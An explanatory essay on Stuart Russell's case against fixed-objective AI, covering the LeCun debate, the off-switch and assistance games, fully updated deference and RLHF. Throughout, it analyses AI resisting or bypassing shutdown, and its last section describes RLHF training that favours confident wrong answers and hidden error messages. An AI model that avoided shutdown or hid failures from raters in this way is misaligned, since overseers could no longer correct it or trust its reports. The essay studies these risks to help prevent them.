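# Stuart Russell's 2019 case against the standard model of AI, revisited

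## What did Russell say was wrong with AI, and what did he predict?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded and leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which first appeared in 1995 and may be the most popular textbook in the field. In October 2019 he published a book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In it he argues that AI researchers have defined their goal wrongly, and that the mistake becomes more dangerous the better they succeed. He defended this thesis in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a two-hour interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The interview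 came out on 22 June 2020, though it is often dated 2019.

### The standard model

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have mostly counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that it acts in ways likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine pursues it. Russell calls this the standard model. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. The modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in 1944 that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their theory does not specify where the preferences come from. That does little harm when the agent is a person, who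 is entitled to goals of their own. Russell thinks the error was applying the same definition to machines.

Much of his argument concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. At each step the machine observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that hands out these numbers, and a policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. Training searches for the policy that maximises

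$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the method favours a sensible objective. Russell's example is chess: reward a program for losing and it will become extremely good at losing quickly. He also pointed out that many such programs hold no internal representation of their objective, so they have no means of asking whether it is the wrong one.

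In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in a 1998 paper, a machine observes behaviour and infers the objective behind it. The Bayesian version starts with a probability for each goal a person might have, then raises the probability of goals that would explain what the person does. For example, someone who presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the notes is probably withdrawing money, but if they then step back and repeat the same actions in front of a camera, they are probably acting in a film.

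### Midas, the coffee robot and the critics

Russell uses the story of King Midas to illustrate any objective that omits something its author cares about. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell's favourite laboratory example is a simulation by Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve creatures that could run. Sims scored them, as Russell recalls it, on the top speed of their centre of mass, and evolution produced enormously tall trees that fell over.

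Russell argued that we can't count on being able to switch such a machine off, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He set out the logic in a 2019 Facebook argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose a robot's only reward, say 1, comes from delivering coffee. A human will switch it off on the way with probability $p$, unless it presses a button that disables the human. Its expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy for any $p$ above zero, even though the robot's design includes no survival instinct or desire for power.

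LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more when the machine behaved badly. In the toy problem, a safeguard term is a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, so the robot presses only if $p$ exceeds $c$. LeCun also suggested building specialised machines to neutralise rogue ones. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, his co-author on the article that began the thread, objected that attacking humans is rarely optimal for a robot because it is risky. Russell answered that it was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. That is true, but it doesn't show how closely real problems resemble his. TurnTrout later complained in *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the thread had argued about the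 quantity that mattered, the probability that seeking power is optimal.

The coffee argument therefore depends on the Midas argument. A single penalty fixes a toy robot, but the real disagreement between Russell and his critics is whether a finite list of penalties can fix a capable machine in the open world. Russell argued this point most fully against the psychologist Steven Pinker in a podcast debate a week before the Wiblin interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker held that the scare stories are self-refuting, because a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent by any ordinary standard. He said that even a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, and that engineers test things before they hand over control. He also thought the worry did harm by drawing clever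 people away from climate change and nuclear war.

Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. A machine's goals, however many it has, amount to a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will tend to push whatever the list omits to extreme values whenever doing so gets a little more of what the list contains. Extensive testing can also miss faults, as it did when Intel shipped a Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong.

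This seems to me the stronger side of the argument over whether objectives can be complete, though it does not settle how bad the omissions would be. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and act on them. He disputed the idea that they would do so without anyone discussing how the machines might fail.

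### The recommender example

Russell's main evidence that wrong objectives already do harm came from the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. If such a system uses reinforcement learning with clicks as its reward, it can earn clicks by learning what people like, but also by showing them items that change their tastes and make them easier to predict. Somebody with strong and distinctive political opinions is easier to predict than somebody without them. The system can change people in this way without any concept of politics or human beings.

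Russell told Wiblin that the example was "totally hypothetical", since he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs. Minutes later he said the algorithms had already learned how to manipulate people, and in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he hedged only on whether this was adding to political extremism. He was still telling the World Economic Forum (2022) that hundreds of nudges a day can greatly change people's beliefs and preferences. Yet his argument depends on whether the platforms use reinforcement learning, which he did not know. By his own account, a system that only learns to predict clicks from past examples may narrow a person's interests, but it lacks a reinforcement learner's incentive to shift them.

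Later studies give the strong version of this claim little support. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Annie Chen and colleagues found in the same year that viewers of extremist YouTube channels were mostly people who already held resentful views, and that recommendations rarely led other viewers to those channels. Neither study tests Russell's mechanism directly. The feed experiment was short, and it could not measure any effects that years of using the ranked feed had already had.

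He also used the example to show how institutions respond, but he misremembered it in a way that strengthened the story. In the interview he said LeCun had admitted that Facebook stopped targeting clicks because they were the wrong objective. In the thread, LeCun said only that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier; Russell added the reason himself. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because, in his view, side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them.

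That is close to the view of Rohin Shah, who was then a doctoral student at Russell's own centre. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually and fail in small ways first, and that developers would then fix the underlying fault instead of patching over it. When Wiblin put this to Russell, Russell said he was optimistic too, but that people don't always fix the problems they notice. He said that social media companies had changed their metrics a little and carried on, and that it took about a century to get from the drug disasters of the 1800s to a properly functioning drug regulator.

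Shah also did not think a trained neural network divides neatly into an objective and an intelligence that serves it. In his view, training leaves the network with habits that went along with high reward, and it acts on them without working out what would bring the most reward. LeCun had said something similar about the systems of 2019. If they are right, the theorem about the coffee robot holds for an idealised optimiser but is less informative about trained networks. Shah, who now leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he still knew of no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, although he finds the possibility plausible enough to work on.

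### Three principles and their gaps

Russell proposes replacing the standard model with machines whose only purpose is to realise human preferences. Such a machine would begin uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence about them. Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests and even the novels people write about one another.

A machine that must serve human preferences doesn't need a separate rule of self-preservation, like the one in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It keeps itself in working order only because people benefit. It should also sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces, since people do not want to become helpless. Its safety comes from being uncertain about what people want. If a person shouts "stop", an uncertain machine takes the shout as evidence that it has misunderstood,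 while a machine that is sure of its objective learns nothing from it. Russell's group formalizes this as an assistance game, in which the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows at the start.

Learning what people want from their behaviour is hard because people make mistakes. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would infer that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose.

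Russell acknowledged that the principles do not guarantee safety. There is no theorem showing that a machine built on them would stay safe on vastly more powerful hardware, and he thought one of the biggest loopholes was in the theory itself. The theory treats the machine's program as outside the world, able to act on the world but not on itself. A real machine is part of the world and could change itself, for example by telling a human to replace one of its chips. He compared this to computer security, where an attacker can get around a provably unbreakable code by bouncing a laser off the window to find out what someone is typing.

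Another gap in Russell's proposal is that human preferences change with experience, so a machine built to satisfy them could change them to make them easier to satisfy. This is especially awkward for Russell because he criticized recommender systems for doing the same thing. He conceded to Pinker that anything a machine does will affect what people want, and that nobody knows which effects are acceptable.

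### The predictions

Several claims in the 80,000 Hours episode can be checked against later events. Wiblin, not Russell, made two of them, in an opening summary of the book that he based largely on one by Shah.

- Progress towards general AI depends more on conceptual breakthroughs than on computing power (Wiblin's summary).
- Human-level AI is "a fair way off".
- Within a few years everyone will say they never believed in fixed objectives, and nobody will admit to having changed their mind.
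- Commercial demand will favour machines that learn preferences, because people will pay more for, say, an assistant that knows when they like to hold meetings (Wiblin's summary).
- A ban on AI research, or a law requiring the three principles, would be premature while nobody knows how to build systems that follow them.

Russell's claim that AI still needed breakthroughs has fared badly. He listed the missing pieces as language and common sense, cumulative learning, handling hierarchies of ideas, and deciding what to think about next. In the interview, he said that the plausible text of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was no breakthrough in itself. In 2022 he still thought it overly optimistic to expect more data or computing power to suffice, and he expected the field to move back within a decade towards systems built on logic and probability. As of December 2026, it has not. The leading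 systems are large neural networks of the same general kind as GPT-2. They do original mathematics and long stretches of professional programming, and their understanding of language came largely from scale.

New ideas did matter, above all the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before they answer. Shah said in 2025 that progress had been fairly smooth relative to the computing power and labour put in. Since labour includes people having ideas, this doesn't cleanly separate the effect of new ideas from that of computing power. Of the problems on the list, cumulative learning is perhaps the most likely to be still unsolved.

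Russell refused to give Wiblin a date, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he would be reasonably confident of superintelligent AI by the end of the century. He said most experts expected it around the middle. In 2019, Shah gave even odds of human-level AI within two decades, and a 30–40% chance that it would come through essentially current techniques. Russell's forecast runs to 2100 and hasn't been refuted, but his "a fair way off" now looks too slow, and Shah's guess looks better. Russell did foresee that progress would be uneven. He expected capabilities to broaden in fits and starts, with no single moment of arrival, and to change the world well before any machine was superhuman at everything.

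Russell's error on timing weakens his remedy more than his warning, which never depended on a date. The remedy needed time. He told Wiblin that standard AI's well-defined problems came from centuries of work in philosophy and mathematics, and that researchers would have to redo all of that work for machines that do not know their objective.

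## Would a machine unsure of our preferences let us switch it off?

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off rests on a theorem about a small game. The proof is a few lines long, and nearly all the dispute since has been about the assumptions, especially what the machine initially believes about people.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the general game, with Russell as a co-author. It has two players, a human $H$ and a machine $R$, and these parts:

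- a set $S$ of states of the world, and a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ giving the chance of each next state
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the human wants
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players share
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probabilities of each starting state and each $\theta$, which both players know
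- a discount factor $\gamma$.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of $\theta$ drawn from the prior, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players observe the state, act, and see each other's actions. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of the same rewards, but the machine never observes those rewards. Since the reward is the human's, a machine that learns that people like coffee in the morning will make coffee for them rather than try to get it for itself. $\theta$ stays fixed throughout, so the definition doesn't cover preferences that change.

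Now suppose the human follows a known policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each action for a person with each possible $\theta$. This is the human model. Once it is fixed, the human is just another part of the machine's environment, and the machine faces a planning problem for one agent that cannot see everything relevant, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the human's actions are clues to it. After each one, the machine updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

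$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The machine needs no special reward for asking questions here, because a question is worth asking whenever the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough. But its updated beliefs about what the person wants are only as good as its model of how that person behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done had they wanted something else.

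Real people also adapt to the machine. In an example from Hadfield-Menell's paper, $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The human makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the machine initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A machine that assumes people act as if they were alone would conclude only that $\theta$ is above one half, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The human does better to make one of each. That is worth only 1, but a machine that expects the human to teach it will infer that the human values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

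Finding the best pair of policies is harder than planning against a fixed human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this problem too reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible $\theta$. The POMDP has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, which makes the problem far easier than cooperative games in general. The coordinator still has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules to choose from. With ten actions and ten values of $\theta$, that is ten billion rules. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on a plan beforehand.

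### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced all this to one decision. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. If the machine bypasses the human and acts, it expects $E[U]$. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. It can also announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human lets it proceed exactly when $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never below $U$ and never below 0,

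$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

This works only if the human's choice carries information about the action's value. If the switch let the action through at random with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $pE[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting, worth $E[U]$, and switching off, worth 0. An agent that cannot learn more about its reward can average over the possible rewards and behave exactly as if it were certain.

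*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to the owner, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the owner approves, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

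Now let the owner give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever $U$ is. Asking is then worth

$$(1-e)\,E[\max(U,0)] + e\,E[\min(U,0)] = 18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e,$$

which beats booking only while $e$ is below about 0.31. The margin shrinks quickly as the machine grows more confident:

| Machine's belief about $U$ (uniform) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers while $e$ is below |
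|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | about 0.31 |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | about 0.012 |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

In the last row, the machine is sure that the booking is good. It is indifferent between acting and asking a human who never makes mistakes, but it prefers to act if there is any chance that the human will make one.

People probably make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, which helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. If the machine's belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

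$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track $U$. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if those corrections were random.

The machine is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers could try to make a machine safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in their simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait while reducing the machine's value to its users. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

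### Fully updated deference

The machine in the last row of the table resembles one that has finished learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think this defeats the proposal, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out their argument. The machine defers because the human knows something it doesn't. But it could also learn this by observing people, and would then have no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

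Suppose the machine has narrowed the human's goal down to two equally likely candidates. If it pursues a compromise, it scores 50 whichever is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less efficiently and score 60. If these are its only options, it shuts down. But if it can avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, it scores 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this problem. In their game the human's choice is the only source of information, and they wrote that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

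Scott Alexander gave a more vivid version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). In his example, a botched attempt to teach a machine human values leaves it wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure what that colour is, so it has something to learn from people. It asks them, hears "red", then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

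Russell replied that this machine is certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except making paperclips in one of several colours. He also denied that resisting shutdown to keep observing has no downside. Observing may use scarce resources or block the train tracks, so unless the machine is sure that people would allow it, it has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain. It stops learning when it expects that no further evidence would be worth gathering, and he thought that by then any learning rule anyone can currently write down would have settled on goals far from what people value.

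For Astral Codex Ten, the crux was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that no one could correct. If the machine's prior includes the truth and its model of people is accurate, it stops deferring only because it knows what people want, and losing the switch does little harm. If either is badly wrong, people need the switch, and the machine may not let them use it. So MIRI is right that uncertainty about preferences gives no independent protection against mistakes in how the designers set up that uncertainty. That doesn't mean such mistakes are inevitable or would be fatal.

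Rohin Shah accepts that an ideal assistant would eventually refuse to be switched off, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He compares it to caring parents, who would not kill themselves because their toddler, in a rage, wished them dead. He also thinks a well-specified assistant would go on learning for a very long time. With a billion years to act, it could spend a thousand learning a single fact about human preferences, and that would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards.

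He conceded that the safety margins might be very narrow, because a slightly wrong model of humans could produce a slightly wrong goal, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He was not sure of this, though. People give a great deal of evidence that they do not want to be murdered, and a machine would have to misread all of it. That seems a fair answer to the paperclip story but a weaker one to subtler errors, such as mistaking what people habitually do for what they would choose on reflection.

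### Wrong priors, repeated decisions and costly questions

The hotel example shows how a wrong prior can mislead the assistant. Suppose its designers gave it a prior that puts the booking's value between 5 and 15, but the owner hates the hotel and would value it at −30. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a value that starts at zero probability stays there however strongly the owner objects, and the assistant has to treat the refusal as a mistake. A wrong human model can have the same effect even when the prior is sound, for instance if the model greatly overstates how often people refuse things they would like.

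Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the parameterised reward function removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for machines whose obedience would depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on an entire prior being correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the theorem applies only to a machine already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody has a reliable way to build one. Shah similarly doubts whether deep learning can produce a machine that reasons this way.

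The theorem also covers only a single decision, and repetition changes the incentives. If there are 100 rounds and the human says "off" to the first proposal, the machine learns that this proposal was bad, but it may have a better one for the second round. Doing nothing for a round therefore has a higher expected value than shutting down. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because "off" can then mean that none of the machine's possible actions is worth taking. But this gives the human the harder task of judging everything the machine might do later.

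*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, also lists among the result's assumptions that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. If a question reduces it by $c$, the original hotel assistant asks only when $c$ is below 8, and the more confident one, with a range of −10 to +90, only when $c$ is below 0.5. People would often want this, because an assistant that asked permission to pick up each mug would be useless. But a machine that acts without asking when it is fairly confident is safe only if its confidence is well founded. These failures are milder than the one in the paperclip story, because a machine that idles instead of shutting down has still dropped the plan that the human rejected.

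### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Russell and colleagues at Russell's centre dropped that assumption but still assumed the human was perfectly rational.

In their main example a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The machine has code that works on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

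| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the machine instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4, and no other pair of policies does better. Both are therefore better off, by the payoff they share, when the machine bypasses a rational human on the older code.

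Informing the human better might restore deference. Garber and colleagues proved that it does in the extreme case where the human knows everything the machine knows, since the machine can then always defer without loss. Full communication also works. If the machine could report which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2.

Giving the person more information, or letting the machine send a limited set of messages, can make the machine defer less. The longer version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), has a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the best machine always asks. When the person sees the full number, the best machine asks about only one of the two kinds of code. In one construction, adding a single possible message takes the machine from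 always asking to almost never asking. This happens because asking is itself a signal. In the first game, a person who is asked can infer that the machine has the newer code. New information or a new message changes which signals are most useful, so the best plan may involve fewer questions.

Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff in such a model can be worrying even if the human gains on average, because the payoff may leave out some of what people care about. They don't know how often their constructed cases resemble real ones. The result matters because advanced machines will probably know much that their users do not, and because the machine avoids shutdown in these cases even though nobody has made an error in the prior or the reward.

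### Must the machine value what the human's choice reveals?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth, a philosopher, doubts that advanced machines would meet these conditions. Designers might want a machine to give extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, and such a machine can rationally avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine that understood its own limits would give some probability to updating wrongly. Even a small probability can make it rational to avoid free information in some situations.

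This shows that the guarantee has exceptions, but not that they are common. Neth's other argument matters more in practice because it applies to a machine that meets all of Good's conditions. Learning the human's answer is valuable to such a machine, but deferring also requires it to obey the answer. For example, suppose the assistant that puts the hotel's value between −10 and +90 thinks its owner gives a misleading answer 2% of the time. After a "no", it still sees about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, booking has an expected value of about +2.8, so the assistant would book the hotel despite her answer.

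Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens deference. Neth adds that this error brings back the problem that uncertainty was meant to solve. Russell wanted to spare designers from having to write down the right objective. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the machine obeys depends on its prior, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down.

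### Ranking deference first

The proposal in Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, is to reward deference directly. ("Corrigible" is the field's word for a machine that accepts correction and shutdown.) Nayebi gives the machine five separate objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The total score is a weighted sum,

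$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0,$$

with gaps between the weights large enough that no gain lower down can pay for a loss at the top. The deference score $U_1$ is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching off, so the choice to wait gains $2\alpha_1$. The most it could cost in truthfulness, side effects and task reward together is $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task reward. If $2\alpha_1$ is greater than that, the machine always waits, whatever it knows and however irrational the human is. In the original file-deletion game, where the machine can send no messages, it would ask every time and accept an average of 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the machine has learned imperfectly, with a bound on the probability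 of failure that grows with the errors.

Nayebi's scheme resembles the safeguard terms that Yann LeCun proposed to Russell in 2019, but adds a rule for how large the terms must be. It also gives up the central part of Russell's idea, that the machine stops because a person's "stop" is evidence about what people want. Nayebi's machine waits because waiting scores higher than anything else it could do, and as *The Oversight Game* (2025) observes, this requires no uncertainty about preferences. Designers write the safety objectives as a fixed list, so that part of the machine still follows the standard model, and the list has to define deference and irreversible harm correctly.

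A machine built this way would wait for the toddler's approval as readily as an adult's. It would also ask before every action, and the model doesn't account for the human attention this would take. Nayebi also proves that a machine can accept correction without doing good, or the reverse. To show that his own design benefits people on average, he has to assume that a vigilant human switches the machine off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown. His machine defers even when the human makes mistakes, but those mistakes still affect whether deferring does any good.

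## Did training on human feedback replace the standard model?

While theorists argued over the off-switch game, AI companies adopted a simpler way to get an objective from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and its competitors did much the same. RLHF could be seen as ending the standard model, because nobody writes the objective down any more, or as keeping the standard model and changing only where the objective comes from.

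### From comparisons to an objective

Developers first train a neural network to imitate a vast collection of text by predicting the next word. The resulting model $\pi_0$ gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. It has no particular tendency to be helpful, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers usually train it on some examples of good answers before they collect any comparisons.

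Raters then see two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model $r$, a network that gives each answer a score, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can work. Each value of $\sigma$ corresponds to exactly one difference in score, so the exact choice probabilities for every pair would reveal all the raters' scores, up to an added constant. This holds only if raters choose as the formula assumes and can see everything that matters.

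In the last stage, reinforcement learning searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For any one prompt, the whole expression equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

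$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalisation.

Suppose a model cannot solve some problem, and either gives a confident wrong answer or admits that it failed. Raters who can't check the answer prefer the confident one 70% of the time. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$, which is $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, the optimum looks like this:

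| β | Odds of the wrong answer multiply by | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 41% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 98% |

When $\beta$ is small, a moderate bias among raters makes the model nearly always give the answer they favor. The 30% who preferred the honest answer may have been the ones who checked, but in the formula their votes only narrow the gap. A large $\beta$ reduces this effect but also limits what the model can learn from raters when they are right. Developers usually stop well short of the optimum and keep collecting new comparisons, so the last row shows the direction in which training pushes the model rather than a typical result.

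### Was this what Russell had asked for?

There is a fair case that training on human feedback did replace the standard model. The objective comes from human behaviour, as Russell's principles require, and Lang and colleagues, including Russell, class RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, where the human acts only by stating preferences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell said that some of OpenAI's work "seems to fit within the assistance game paradigm", although Wiblin had asked him about debate and iterated amplification rather than RLHF.

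Rohin Shah gave Russell more credit after chatbots became popular. He said that RLHF had dramatically changed the old practice of writing reward functions by hand, and that much of the early work on it took place at CHAI. He thought ChatGPT and its rivals looked very much like assistants in Russell's sense, and counted this as a successful prediction. But he doubted that CHAI's research on assistance games had done much to produce them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits the invention of RLHF to Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI.

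RLHF resembles an assistance game less closely in the details of training. In an assistance game, the machine keeps a probability distribution over the reward parameters and updates it after everything the human does. In RLHF, developers fit one estimate of the reward to the raters' comparisons, freeze it, and optimise against it. They may later collect more data and fit a new reward model, but the model in training does not choose what raters are asked. Raters also differ from the human player in an assistance game, because they judge the outputs they are shown without choosing their answers to teach the machine.

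Making the reward model uncertain would not fix this by itself. As in the off-switch game, uncertainty changes what a machine does only if the machine can still learn something. If no more feedback arrives during training, the model does best by treating the average of the candidate reward functions as certainly correct.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also doesn't require the trained model to be uncertain about what people want. The model may learn to ask clarifying questions, but only because raters liked them. Russell might not have considered this a fatal flaw. He told Wiblin in 2020 that he didn't know whether a machine would need an explicit model of human preferences or could be built to act in accordance with his principles without one, just as a chess program can play without being able to reason about the rules. If behaviour is what matters, the dispute depends on whether models trained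 on feedback admit their errors, ask before they act and stop when told to.

### What models learn from being rated

The oldest worry is about raters who see only part of what happened. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages. Suppose that leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. A rater who sees no error message, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, values the result at −3. This is higher than −5, so training favours hiding the error, which is the worst of the three outcomes. The same happens whenever the rater thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the assistant did nothing.

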